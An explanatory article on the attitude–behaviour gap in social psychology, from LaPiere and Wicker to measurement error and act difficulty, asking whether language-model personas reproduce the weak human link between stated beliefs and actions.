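# Do language-model personas reproduce the human gap between attitudes and behaviour?

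## What the gap between attitudes and behaviour is, and how a simulation is tested for it

People often fail to act on the views they express. Social psychologists call this the attitude–behaviour gap, and they have debated its size and meaning since Richard LaPiere's 1934 field study of American hotels and restaurants and Allan Wicker's pessimistic 1969 review of the evidence. Researchers now give a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text) a written description of a person, and record the model's survey answers as that person's. These simulated respondents are cheap and can stand in for people who are hard to reach. If researchers use them to study behaviour, it matters whether they reproduce the human gap between attitudes and behaviour.

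Language-model personas did not reproduce the human gap between attitudes and behaviour in a large comparison on climate change. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used an experiment in which 59,508 people from 62 countries rated statements about climate change and could earn up to eight real trees by working through an online task. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among these people, which is close to no relation. It was 0.39 among personas simulated with a plain prompt by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It rose to 0.49 when the prompt also contained the answers of similar real people, and to 0.75 when the model first had to reason through a theory in which values and beliefs lead to action. Whether this is a defect depends on what a correlation measures, which of several "gaps" a researcher has in mind,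 and how the simulated answers were produced.

### Attitudes, intentions, actions and correlations

An attitude is an evaluation. *Attitudes* (Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues, 2021) adopts the definition of the psychologists Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken, in which a person expresses an attitude by "evaluating a particular entity with some degree of favor or disfavor". A belief is a judgement that something probably has a certain property. The two overlap, but outside evidence can settle at least some beliefs, such as that water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius, while it seldom settles whether someone is right to like a politician. By this standard, the climate statements in Li and Ji's data, such as the claim that climate change poses a serious threat to humanity, measure belief more than attitude.

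Behaviour means overt action. Intention lies between attitude and behaviour. It is what a person says they will or would do, and it is easy to mistake for either of the other two. LaPiere treated the hotels' written replies to his question about Chinese guests as attitudes. Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021) class them as intentions in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, because he had asked what the establishments would do. What a study calls "behaviour" may be an action that a researcher observed, one that participants later reported, or one that they only said they were willing to take.

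A correlation measures how closely two measures move together across people. To compute it, a researcher finds how far each person's two scores are above or below the group averages, in standard deviations (the typical spread of scores), then multiplies each person's two distances and averages the products. The result, *r*, ranges from −1 to 1. An *r* of 1 means that the scores fall exactly on a rising straight line, and an *r* of 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship.

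Squaring *r* gives the share of the differences in one measure that the other accounts for. That share is about 1 per cent in the human climate data (*r* = 0.11) and 56 per cent in the simulation that links belief and behaviour most tightly (*r* = 0.75). If both scores followed bell curves and you picked two people at random, the one with the stronger belief would also have done more about 54 times in 100 at a correlation of 0.11, and about 77 times in 100 at 0.75.

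Coupling here means the correlation between a measure of an attitude or belief and a measure of a behaviour. It doesn't depend on the average of either measure. If everyone in a sample did exactly one hour less of something, the average would fall but the correlation would not change.

### Three different gaps

Writers use "the gap" for quantities that can move independently of each other, which causes a good deal of confusion. One is the difference between how many people say they would do something and how many do it, such as 80 per cent against 20 per cent. Sheeran and Webb (2016) describe this kind of gap in *The Intention–Behavior Gap* when they write that people do not always do what they intend to do. Another is a weak association between attitudes and behaviour, where people with favourable attitudes are hardly more likely to act than people with unfavourable ones. Ajzen and colleagues,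 following work by Schuman and Johnson in 1976, call the first "literal inconsistency" (people fail to carry out a stated intention) and the second "evaluative inconsistency" (a general attitude fails to correlate with a particular act).

The independence is easy to check with an invented example. Ten people rate a community garden on a ten-point scale, and each promises to work there one hour for every point they gave. A full shift is four hours. The table shows two possible outcomes.

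| Person | Rating, and hours promised | Hours worked, case A | Hours worked, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 9 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| **Full shift (4 hours or more)** | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| **Correlation with the rating** | | 1 | 0 |

In case A everyone works three hours less than promised. Eight people promised a full shift and two worked one, so the level gap is 60 percentage points. The coupling is still perfect, because keener people always worked longer. In case B eight people promised a full shift and eight worked one, so the level gap is zero, and the average number of hours also matches what was promised. But people at every rating worked five hours on average, so a person's rating doesn't help predict how long they worked.

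Case A resembles an explanation that Donald Campbell offered in 1963 for much of the apparent inconsistency between what people say and what they do. As Ajzen and colleagues describe it, Campbell took a verbal answer and an overt act as two signs of one underlying disposition, with the act usually the harder of the two. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, explain that marking a box on a survey is very easy, while acting can take effort, time or money. A person of moderate conviction will therefore say yes and then not act, without having changed their mind.

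The evidence for Campbell's account as a general explanation of the gap is mixed. In a 2004 experiment by Ajzen, Brown and Carvajal, some people agreed to a hypothetical donation to a scholarship fund and then declined when the money was real. Their attitudes towards donating were no less favourable than those of people who agreed both times, which is hard to reconcile with Campbell's idea that such people are only mildly in favour. Later work that ranked 50 environmental behaviours by difficulty gave the account more support.

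The correlation also depends on how a researcher scores the answers. Suppose the researcher records case A only as yes or no: promised a full shift or did not, worked one or did not. The correlation drops from 1 to 0.25, although everyone's behaviour is the same. When eight people say yes and only two act, at least six of those who said yes did not act, so a yes-or-no correlation cannot be higher than 0.25. A large level gap can thus lower the measured coupling through the scoring alone. If everybody gives the same answer, there is no variation to correlate. Ajzen and colleagues give the example of very young children. Almost none of them intend to use illicit drugs, so their intentions cannot predict who later will.

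Real data tend to combine both problems, with most of the mismatch among people who intend to act. In health research that Ajzen and colleagues summarise, people who do not intend to use condoms, attend a cancer screening or exercise rarely do so, while between 26 and 57 per cent of those who intend to do so fail to follow through.

The third gap, the effect gap, is the amount by which an intervention, such as a message or an exercise, changes attitudes or intentions more than it changes behaviour. An experiment gives the intervention to some people and withholds it from others. The treatment effect is the average difference in an outcome between the two groups. Ajzen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Webb and Sheeran of 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing intentions. Intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36.

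Coupling does not reveal the effect gap either. Suppose that in case A a leaflet adds two hours to everyone's promise but does not change the hours they work. The correlation between promise and work among the people who received the leaflet is still exactly 1. Conner and Norman (2026), in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, therefore ask whether attitudes and intentions are related to behaviour change and, separately, whether changing them changes behaviour. Correlational studies provide evidence on the first question, but only experiments can answer the second.

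### From a real respondent to a simulated one

A persona simulation starts with survey answers from real people. The researcher uses some of each respondent's answers as a profile and holds back the ones the model must predict. In Li and Ji's study, the profile covered age, gender, country, education, household possessions, self-rated social status, political orientation, and the respondent's estimate of how many climate scientists accept human-caused climate change. A program turned each profile into text. One profile describes a 39-year-old American man with a college education who rated himself 87 on social issues, on a scale from 0 (extremely liberal) to 100 (extremely conservative). He owns a washing machine, a vacuum cleaner and a personal computer, and he estimates that 51 per cent of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change.

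The prompt began with a general instruction to complete the survey as this specific person would, and to put consistency with the person's background ahead of general norms or idealised answers. The profile followed. If the respondent had received one of the experiment's 11 interventions, the prompt also included its text before giving the question and the required answer format. For belief, the model rated four statements from 0 to 100, and for action, it predicted a number of trees from zero to eight. The researchers repeated this for every respondent.

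Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, used much the same procedure with three surveys on misinformation, two from the United States and one from South Korea. Their profiles also described the people with whom the respondent discusses things, which most simulations leave out. The model had to answer from the profile alone and make its best estimate where the profile lacked the information. One item presented the claim that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. On scales from 1 to 7, the model rated the claim's accuracy and its own agreement with a statement of willingness to share the claim with friends or family.

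How closely a model's stated attitude matches its behaviour may depend on whether it answers the two questions in one conversation or in separate ones. In a shared conversation, the model generates the second answer from text that includes the first. A persona that calls climate change a global emergency and then earns no trees reads oddly, and a model that has learned to produce coherent text may well make the second answer fit the first. In separate conversations, the model never sees its other answer, so any correlation must come from the profile, which both prompts contain, and from what the model has learned about how people of that description think and act. The answers are still not independent, because both are based on the same few facts about a person.

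Human respondents usually answer a questionnaire in one sitting and can remember what they said a page earlier. A shared conversation is therefore closer to the human procedure, but separate calls make it easier to find out where a correlation comes from. Both studies used separate calls. Li and Ji told the model to treat each question as part of the same survey session and to stay consistent with its previous responses, which may have led it to portray a more consistent person. But when it predicted the trees, it had no belief ratings of its own to match, so copying from one answer to the other cannot explain the correlation of 0.39.

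Each simulated answer corresponds to a real respondent, so the researcher can compare the simulated and human data. The measure to compare depends on the gap. For the level gap, it is the average or the share of people who act. For coupling, it is the correlation between attitude and behaviour across people. For the effect gap, it is the difference between treated and untreated groups on each outcome. A close match on individual answers or averages does not show that the correlations or treatment effects also match, as the gardeners in case B illustrate.

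The model's output in these tests is behaviour only in a loose sense. In Li and Ji's data, a human score of five trees records work that a person did, while a simulated score of five is a prediction the model generated when asked about that person. The misinformation study asked respondents whether they were willing to share a claim but did not observe whether they shared it. It can therefore test whether a model reproduces the link between belief and intention, but not the link between intention and action.

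Simulated people may turn out too consistent because acting on their attitudes takes them no time, money or effort. *Offsetting behavioral costs with personal attitude* (Kaiser, Kibbe and Hentschke, 2021) proposes that the human gap might itself stem in part from researchers ignoring these demands of real behaviour. Still, a model doesn't have to do a task to predict correctly how people will behave in it. The ordinary regression models that Li and Ji fitted to the human data as a benchmark don't do the task either. A language model could in principle allow for the tedium of the task and forecast that many people who are worried about the climate will give up early. To do that, it would need to have learned how much such demands hold back people of a given description, which can be tested by comparing its forecasts with records of what those people did.

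## What LaPiere and Wicker found, and what their evidence can bear

### LaPiere's journeys and letters

In the early 1930s Richard LaPiere, a sociologist at Stanford University, spent two years travelling the United States by car with a young Chinese couple. Because anti-Chinese feeling was strong, he expected hotels and restaurants to turn the couple away often. Only one of the 251 places they stopped at refused them.

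LaPiere waited six months so people could forget the visit, then wrote to every place to ask whether it would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. The possible answers were yes, no and "depends upon the circumstances". Of the 128 places that replied, 118 (92 per cent) said no. He also wrote to hotels and restaurants that the couple had never visited and got similar answers, so the visit probably did not provoke the refusals. LaPiere published the results in 1934 under the title "Attitudes vs. Actions".

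This is a very large level gap. Ninety-two per cent of those who replied said they would refuse Chinese guests, while fewer than 1 per cent of the places visited had done so. Missing replies cannot explain the gap, because even if the 123 businesses that did not answer had all said they would accept Chinese guests, 47 per cent of the total would still have said no.

The study is almost useless for measuring coupling. Nearly every business that replied wrote "no", and nearly all of them had served the couple, so there was hardly any variation to correlate. Suppose we score each of the 128 businesses that replied on whether it wrote "no" and whether it had turned the couple away. The result depends on the one business that refused them. If it never replied, all 128 had served the couple and the correlation is undefined. If it replied "no", the correlation is 0.03, and if it gave any other answer,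 the correlation is −0.30. We therefore cannot tell from LaPiere's figures whether the owners with the most hostile views treated the couple worse than other owners did.

The letter also didn't match what had happened, because LaPiere asked about Chinese people in general, whereas the staff had met two particular people with an American professor. He attributed the friendly reception to things other than race, such as neat appearance and smiling. An innkeeper could, without contradiction, dislike the idea of Chinese guests and still be glad to have these two. LaPiere was also the only judge of how warmly people received the couple, and he counted curiosity as better than ordinary treatment. The count of refusals depends less on his judgment, since a refusal is hard to misread.

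We also don't know whether the same person gave both answers. A clerk or waitress may have served the couple, and the owner may have answered the letter. The psychologist Ronald Dillehay raised this objection in 1973. Ajzen and colleagues report that he argued that LaPiere's study, and a similar one that Kutner, Wilkins and Yarrow published in 1952, did not properly address the relation between attitudes and behaviour at all. If the clerk is tolerant and the owner is not, each can act consistently with their own attitude even though the hotel's letter contradicts how the couple were treated there.

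*The Seminal Contribution of Richard LaPiere’s Attitudes vs Actions (1934) Research Study* (2010), a commentary in an epidemiology journal, credits LaPiere with measuring real incidents but considers the study impossible to replicate today. In work that Ajzen and colleagues summarise, Howerton, Meltzer and Olson came fairly close to replicating the study in 2012. They asked bed-and-breakfasts about booking a honeymoon stay. Owners declined or ignored an emailed request more often when it seemed to come from a man with a male partner than when it seemed to come from a heterosexual. The researchers found no such difference for women. When they telephoned a different set of bed-and-breakfasts, every one accepted, whatever the caller's apparent sexual orientation.

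The pattern resembles LaPiere's and has similar limits. The emails and calls went to different businesses, so the researchers had no paired answers to correlate. Ignoring a customer's email is also an act, so the study compares an easy way to turn someone away with a more awkward one, rather than an attitude with behaviour.

LaPiere thought of an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, and he did not set out to show that attitudes have no bearing on what people do. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that later writers misread him, and that the mismatch he found was between people's true attitudes and what a questionnaire measures. LaPiere himself described most of what researchers called social attitudes as "a verbal response to a symbolic situation". Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, goes further, arguing that we only infer attitudes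 from behaviour, which includes what people say. If so, LaPiere compared two behaviours, writing a letter and serving a guest, and we need to explain why they differed.

### Campbell's two thresholds

Donald Campbell used LaPiere's study to illustrate his argument that deeds are usually harder than words. Refusing a couple standing at the desk takes more prejudice than refusing "members of the Chinese race" by letter. If each act has its own threshold, people with strong prejudice should refuse both times, those with moderate prejudice should refuse only by letter, and those with none should refuse neither time.

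The account therefore rules out only one combination, which is welcoming Chinese guests by letter and then turning them away in person. The table shows this alongside LaPiere's figures for the 128 businesses that replied, with "depends" not counted as a refusal. The cells give two possible numbers because we don't know whether the business that refused the couple was among the 128 or, if it was, how it answered.

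| | Turned the couple away | Served the couple |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrote "no"** | Strong prejudice, enough for both refusals (0 or 1 business) | Moderate prejudice, enough only for the easy refusal (117 or 118) |
| **Did not write "no"** | Truly inconsistent: the hard refusal without the easy one (0 or 1) | Little or no prejudice (9 or 10) |

Similarly, nobody calls a pupil inconsistent for getting the easy sum on a test right and the hard one wrong. Only the reverse would puzzle us. By this standard, at most one of LaPiere's 128 businesses was inconsistent.

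If Campbell is right, a weak correlation does not by itself show that attitudes and behaviour are inconsistent. Even if every business had followed the rule perfectly, the correlation in this table could not have been higher than 0.03. A simulated innkeeper who writes "no" and then turns the couple away would be more consistent than the real innkeepers, but would be a poor simulation of them, because nearly all of them accepted the couple.

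LaPiere's figures fit Campbell's account, but they could hardly have contradicted it. The account rules out businesses that refused the Chinese couple in person but said by letter that they would accept Chinese guests. Only one business refused in person, so there could be at most one such case. Testing the account requires a situation in which a good number of people do the harder thing, which here was refusing in person.

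Linn's 1965 study of white women students comes closer. Linn asked them whether they would be willing to release photographs of themselves with a Black man to help improve race relations, and later asked them to sign real releases. In the terms used here, the earlier answer is an intention and the signature is an observed act. Saying yes was the easy act, and signing was the hard one. According to Ajzen and colleagues, almost all the women who had said they were unwilling signed very few releases, while only about half of the very willing followed through. Campbell would expect this result, since people who refuse the easy act should rarely do the hard one.

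But other explanations predict the same result. Kruglanski, Baldner and colleagues (2018), in *A new perspective on the attitude-behavior relation*, point out that in the early 1960s a photograph of a white woman with a Black man could endanger both of them, and the woman could at least lose her social standing. Some of Linn's participants may have strongly wanted integration but feared the consequences more. Campbell would say that such a woman was moderately in favour of integration, whereas Kruglanski and colleagues would say that she also had the goal of avoiding those consequences, and that this goal was stronger.

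We can't tell from whether she signed which description is right, because an obstacle can stop a strongly committed person as well as a lukewarm one. To tell, we need a separate measure of how favourable she was, like the one in the scholarship-fund experiment, whose result went against Campbell. Difficulty does matter, though. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005), a meta-analysis of 797 studies, found that the link between attitudes and behaviour is weaker when people see the behaviour as difficult or feel social pressure.

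### Studies that measured the same people twice

Dillehay's objection does not apply to studies that measure both the attitude and the behaviour of each participant. In an early example, published in 1937, Stephen Corey measured college students' attitudes to cheating at the start of a semester, then let them mark their own tests on several occasions, which gave them the chance to cheat. Their attitudes had virtually no correlation with how much they cheated.

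Corey's result concerns the link between attitudes and behaviour in the same individuals, which LaPiere's study could not measure. But it comes from one group of students in one course. A test also makes it hard to isolate the effect of moral views, because a student who knows all the answers has no reason to cheat, whatever they think of cheating. Differences in how well students had prepared could easily hide a modest effect of their attitudes.

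Melvin DeFleur and Frank Westie found a clearer relationship between attitudes and behaviour in 1958. *Behavioral Support for Opinion Change* (Festinger, 1964) describes their procedure. They used a scale to measure the attitudes of 250 college students towards Black Americans. Scores on the scale were very stable, correlating at 0.96 when students took it again five weeks later. They picked 23 students from the most prejudiced quarter and 23 from the least prejudiced, and matched the two groups on other characteristics. They then asked each student to sign an authorisation for the use of a photograph of themselves sitting with a Black person. Students could refuse, allow its use only in laboratory experiments, or agree to wider uses, up to a nationwide publicity campaign.

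| Level of use the student signed for | Prejudiced group | Unprejudiced group |
|---|---|---|
| Below average | 18 | 9 |
| Above average | 5 | 14 |

Attitudes made a difference. Sixty-one per cent of the unprejudiced students signed for more than the average level of use, against 22 per cent of the prejudiced ones. But 14 of the 46 students behaved unlike most of their group. Festinger calls the relationship small, especially given that the students came from the two extremes of attitude.

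The counts give a correlation of about 0.40. The correlation among students in general would probably be lower, because DeFleur and Westie left out the middle half of their 250 students, whose attitudes were close together and would have been a poorer guide to who signed. Choosing only extreme cases is a legitimate way to test whether a relationship exists, but it gives a poor estimate of its size.

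Festinger was mainly interested in the effect gap. He searched for studies that had changed people's attitudes and then looked at their behaviour. With help from colleagues, he found only three, and he had to reinterpret one of them to make it relevant.

The most informative of the three was an experiment by Nathan Maccoby and colleagues with mothers whose only child was between three and twelve months old. Half of the mothers, chosen at random, read a pamphlet that argued for starting toilet training at 24 months. The results cover the mothers who started training within the following year. Immediately after reading the pamphlet, mothers in that group recommended starting 2.3 months later than they had three weeks before, while the comparison group recommended starting slightly earlier than before. About a year after the first interview, the mothers reported when they had actually begun.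 The pamphlet group had started 1.2 months later than they originally recommended, and the comparison group 2.0 months later. The pamphlet changed the mothers' opinions, but if anything those who read it postponed training less than those who did not.

These averages can mislead because they cover only the 34 mothers in each group who had already begun. Most of the children were still under two at the last interview, so a mother who followed the pamphlet exactly would usually not have started yet and would be missing from the comparison. A fairer test is how many mothers had begun by then. If the pamphlet had worked, fewer of its readers should have begun, but 34 of 45 had, against 34 of 47 in the comparison group. The experiment had only 92 mothers, who reported their own behaviour, so it could have missed a modest effect, but there is no sign of one.

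Another of the three studies followed factory foremen through a two-week course on human relations. By the end, the foremen attached more importance to trust and warmth towards their workers. Back on the job, their behaviour did not differ consistently from that of foremen who had not taken it.

### Wicker's review

By the late 1960s, researchers had published at least 45 studies comparing people's stated attitudes with behaviour expected to match them. They had tried to predict absenteeism from job satisfaction, attendance at union meetings from attitudes to unions, and cheating from attitudes to cheating. In many of the studies, attitudes predicted behaviour poorly, but each study was easy to dismiss because of some flaw. Allan Wicker's 1969 review brought the studies together, which made their results much harder to dismiss.

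Wicker concluded that attitudes were far more likely to be unrelated or only slightly related to actions than closely related to them. He wrote that the correlations were "rarely above .30" and often "near zero". With a correlation of .30, differences in attitude account for 9 per cent of the differences in behaviour. He also saw "little evidence to support the postulated existence of stable, underlying attitudes" that shape both what people say and what they do.

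Wicker also cited Victor Vroom's analysis of 15 studies that compared employees' attitudes to their work with their employers' ratings of their performance. Kruglanski and colleagues give the overall correlation as 0.14, and add that one study with an unusually high and questionable result had raised it. Campbell's thresholds do little to explain this low correlation, because performance ratings usually vary a good deal between workers.

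Thresholds matter more in Dean's 1958 study of factory workers and their union. About 80 per cent of the workers attended no meetings, and 91 per cent of these absentees had favourable attitudes towards the union. With so many workers in favour and so few attending, the yes-or-no correlation between attitude and attendance could not have gone above about 0.14, even if everyone at the meetings had been favourable. The figures may therefore make attitudes look like a poorer guide to behaviour than they were.

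Another question in Dean's survey better separated workers who attended union meetings from those who stayed away. Sixty-nine per cent of attenders thought that working conditions had improved since the union arrived, against 37 per cent of non-attenders, a correlation of roughly 0.26. Kruglanski and colleagues take this as a hint that people act on a favourable attitude when they see some use in acting. But workers who went to meetings might equally have heard more about what the union had achieved. How well "attitudes" predicted attendance depended heavily on which question researchers treated as the attitude.

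The review caused "a real fracas among scholars", according to Frymier and Nadler's *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors* (2017). It surprised many psychologists, who had treated attitudes as the key to understanding behaviour and had spent the years after the Second World War studying how to change them, but not sociologists, who had long put more weight on social context and norms.

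Some defenders of the attitude concept suspected that people had given respectable answers instead of honest ones. This would explain why workers praise their union but never attend its meetings, or why students say they support integration but hesitate when given a form to sign. It fits LaPiere's findings less well, because the owners professed more prejudice than they showed, unless refusing Chinese guests was the respectable answer in their towns. Researchers tried to avoid the problem by using disguised questionnaires and bodily measures such as heart rate and sweating. According to Ajzen and colleagues, some of the disguised tests proved too unreliable, and many of the bodily measures seemed to detect arousal instead of attitude.

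In 1974 Herbert Kelman argued that Wicker had concentrated on experiments and neglected surveys, in which attitudes and behaviour agreed much better. This is a fair point about how far the review generalises. But surveys often rely on people's own reports of what they did, and someone who has just stated an attitude may remember or report their behaviour in a way that fits it. Self-reporting could therefore partly explain the better agreement in surveys.

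Wicker's evidence supports his first conclusion much better than his second. In the studies he gathered, attitudes were usually a weak guide to the behaviour researchers chose to observe, and Dillehay's objection rules out only a few of those studies. But this doesn't show that people have no stable attitudes. DeFleur and Westie's students gave almost the same answers five weeks apart, yet many of them signed, or declined to sign, contrary to those answers. When a person acts, a stable opinion can compete with fear, effort and other people's expectations.

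Wicker's usual ceiling of 0.30 summarises studies that differed in their samples, the attitudes measured, the difficulty of the behaviour and the scoring. Each of these can raise or lower a correlation, so 0.30 is not a fixed human value and is a poor benchmark for simulated people. In Li and Ji's climate study, personas given a plain prompt reached 0.39, which is above Wicker's ceiling but close to the result for DeFleur and Westie's extreme groups. That is too high because the correlation was 0.11 among real people who answered the same questions and did the same task.

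## When human attitudes predict behaviour well and when they do not

Correlations between people's attitudes and their observed behaviour vary far more than Wicker's ceiling of 0.30 suggests. *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (Glasman and Albarracín, 2006) reports correlations from −0.20, in a study of students' opinions on new university rules, to 0.73, in a study of real political candidates. Much of this variation comes from what the researchers asked, which acts they counted, how accurately they measured attitudes and behaviour, and how hard the acts were.

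### Asking about the act itself

In the mid-1970s, Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen argued that many researchers had asked people about one thing and observed another. Their principle of correspondence, now usually called compatibility, was that measures of attitude and behaviour should match in action, target, context and time. For example, Armitage and Christian (2003) explain in *From Attitudes to Behaviour* that a person's attitude to exercising in the gym next week to get fit should be closely related to how much they exercise there, and less closely to how fit they are.

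*Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation* (Davidson and Jaccard, 1979) reports the best-known demonstration, a survey that followed women's use of contraception over time. According to Armitage and Christian, women's general attitudes to contraception correlated at only 0.08 with their use of the pill, while a more specific attitude measure correlated at 0.57 for the same women and the same behaviour. The general measure therefore accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in pill use, and the specific measure for about 32 per cent.

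A woman who approves of contraception may still not take the pill, because she uses another method, wants a child or worries about side effects. These reasons can affect her answer if she is asked about taking the pill herself, but not if she is asked about contraception in general. Specific questions therefore predict behaviour better. They also explain less, because a woman who says that taking the pill would be a good thing for her to do has almost said that she plans to take it, so the correlation of 0.57 is weak evidence that women's broader values determine their choice.

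In studies that Ajzen and colleagues review, general attitudes to the church had a median correlation of 0.19 with acts such as attending services and giving money, while attitudes to the specific act of using birth control had a median correlation of 0.68 with contraceptive use. These were separate studies of very different behaviours, so the contrast could have other causes. A 1995 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) by Stephen Kraus provides better evidence, because it combined eight studies that varied how specific the attitude question was. Armitage and Christian report that, in this analysis, specific attitudes predicted specific behaviours significantly better than general ones did.

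Attitudes also predict behaviour better when people state their opinion and act in similarly public or private settings. In the experiments that Glasman and Albarracín collected, the average correlation between attitude and behaviour was 0.54 when the settings matched, and 0.37 when people gave their opinion in private and then acted in public, or the reverse. It also mattered whether people had the same kind of consideration in mind both times. The average correlation was 0.56 when people thought about their feelings and then did something for fun, or thought about reasons and then did something useful. It was 0.23 when the two did not match.

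In Li and Ji's climate study, the measures of human belief and behaviour match poorly by these standards. The belief statements mentioned neither the online task nor the trees, so the compatibility principle predicts a low correlation.

### Counting many acts instead of one

When a researcher wants to know what a general attitude predicts, the remedy is to measure a wider range of behaviour. The psychologist Louis Thurstone pointed out in 1931 that two people with the same attitude may express it differently. If one churchgoer gives money and another gives time, a researcher who records only donations will conclude that the second person's behaviour doesn't match their attitude.

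Weigel and Newman (1976), in *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure*, tested this idea in a field experiment. They measured the environmental attitudes of 44 residents of a medium-sized town with an established scale, then over the next eight months offered each resident chances to take part in various environmental activities. Attitudes corresponded better with behaviour across the activities than with behaviour in single activities. With only 44 people, though, an observed correlation of 0.30 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.55.

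An experiment by Sivacek and Crano in 1982 shows how large the improvement can be. They asked students for their attitudes to a proposed exam that would be required for graduation. They then recorded whether each student signed a petition against it or volunteered to help the campaign, and how many hours they pledged. The table gives the correlations that Ajzen and colleagues report for all students, for those the exam would affect least, and for those it would affect most.

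| Students | Attitude and each single act | Attitude and an index of all three |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.34 to 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Least affected third | 0.24 to 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Most affected third | 0.60 to 0.74 | 0.82 |

Combining the acts raised the correlation in every group. Having a personal stake also raised it, and the two together increased it from as low as 0.24 to 0.82. But all the acts opposed the same exam, and pledging hours was only a promise to act. Weigel and Newman's activities, spread over eight months of ordinary life, were a more demanding test.

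The gain from combining acts follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that a researcher standardises *k* acts so that they have the same spread and adds them up. If each act has a correlation of *r* with the attitude, and any two acts have a correlation of *c* with each other, then:

correlation of the attitude with the total = *k* × *r* / √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1) × *c*)

If ten acts each correlate at 0.30 with an attitude and at 0.20 with one another, their total correlates with the attitude at 0.57. The reasons for doing or skipping a particular act, such as a busy weekend or a broken bicycle, partly cancel out, while the attitude influences all ten acts in the same direction.

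If the acts correlate at 0.60 with one another, their total correlates with the attitude at only 0.38. Very similar acts share the same obstacles, so adding more of them does less to cancel out the obstacles' effects. In the climate data, the score of zero to eight trees comes from repeating one task in one sitting, so it is closer to a single act than to Weigel and Newman's eight months of varied opportunities.

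### What measurement error does to a correlation

Random error in either measure also weakens the correlation that a researcher observes. People misread questions or tick the wrong box, and observers miscount. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that does not come from such error. The effect on the correlation is:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of attitude × reliability of behaviour)

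The formula works because random errors in the attitude scores are unrelated to random errors in the behaviour scores. The errors increase the spread of each set of scores but do not change how much attitude and behaviour vary together. A correlation divides that shared variation by the product of the two spreads, so the errors make the correlation smaller.

For example, suppose that the true correlation is 0.50, the attitude scale has a reliability of 0.80 and the record of behaviour has a reliability of 0.50. The observed correlation would be about 0.32, which is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of 0.80 × 0.50, or 0.63. Measurement error would then explain nearly all of the difference between 0.50 and the 0.30 that Wicker found correlations rarely exceeded.

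Better attitude scales cannot on their own make up for an unreliable measure of behaviour. If the behaviour measure has a reliability of 0.25, the observed correlation will be no more than half the true one, even with a perfect attitude scale. Early researchers often took great care over their questionnaires but measured behaviour by observing a single convenient act.

The formula also explains why combining acts raises the correlation. We can treat each of the ten acts in the example as an imperfect sign of a general tendency to behave in a certain way. One act then has a reliability of 0.20, and the total of ten has a reliability of 0.71. If the attitude measure is free of error, a true correlation of 0.67 between the attitude and the general tendency gives the figures above, 0.30 for one act and 0.57 for ten.

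Here, however, a measure's reliability depends on what it is used to measure. A perfectly accurate record that someone did not give money to the church is a reliable measure of giving, but an unreliable measure of support for the church, since the person may have given time. The reliability used in the formula should match what the researcher wants to predict, whether the donation or the support, because using the wrong one can make a weak relationship look strong.

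Measurement error cannot explain every low correlation between attitudes and behaviour. Armitage and Christian give a correlation of 0.02 for Corey's study of cheating, which used a highly reliable attitude scale. If that scale had a reliability of 0.90 and the measure of cheating only 0.30, the correlation corrected for measurement error would still be 0.04.

Error can also push a correlation up. The formula assumes that errors in the two measures are unrelated, which is doubtful when the same person reports both their attitude and their behaviour on one form. Some people tick high numbers whatever the question, and others give answers that make them look virtuous. In the earlier example, if the errors in the two measures had a correlation of 0.30, the observed correlation would rise from 0.32 to 0.41 with no change in the true relationship. This probably helps explain why studies in Kraus's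 meta-analysis that relied on self-reported behaviour tended to find higher correlations.

### How hard the act is

Campbell's idea that deeds are usually harder than words leads to a more general account, in which attitude and behaviour both express a single disposition. Kaiser and Wilson describe the relation between a person's attitude and the costs of an act as compensatory, meaning that a stronger attitude can make up for a higher cost. The standard way to write this is as an equation:

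log odds of acting = strength of attitude − difficulty of the act

The odds are the chance that a person acts divided by the chance that they do not, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. When attitude and difficulty are equal, the person has a 50 per cent chance of acting. "Difficulty" covers anything that makes an act less likely for everyone, including effort, expense and embarrassment.

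The invented example below applies the equation to three groups of equal size, whose attitudes have strengths of −1, 0 and 1.

| Difficulty of the act | Weak attitude (−1) | Middling attitude (0) | Strong attitude (1) | Correlation of attitude with acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy (−3) | 88% act | 95% act | 98% act | 0.17 |
| Moderate (0) | 27% act | 50% act | 73% act | 0.38 |
| Very hard (3) | 2% act | 5% act | 12% act | 0.17 |

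Attitude has the same effect on the log odds in every row. Yet the correlation in the last column is less than half as large for the very easy and very hard acts as for the moderate one, because nearly everyone behaves alike when an act is very easy or very hard, as in LaPiere's study. A lower correlation for a hard act therefore doesn't show that people have stopped following their attitudes.

Researchers have disagreed about how an act's difficulty affects the link between attitudes and behaviour. Kaiser and Schultz (2009), in *The Attitude-Behavior Relationship*, tested three rival models on survey data from five studies of environmental behaviour. In the first model, the link gets steadily stronger as acts get harder. In the second, it gets weaker. In the third, it follows a curve, as it does in the table. The first model makes sense if people do easy acts for all sorts of reasons but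 only committed people do hard ones. The second makes sense if hard acts depend mostly on money, time and opportunity.

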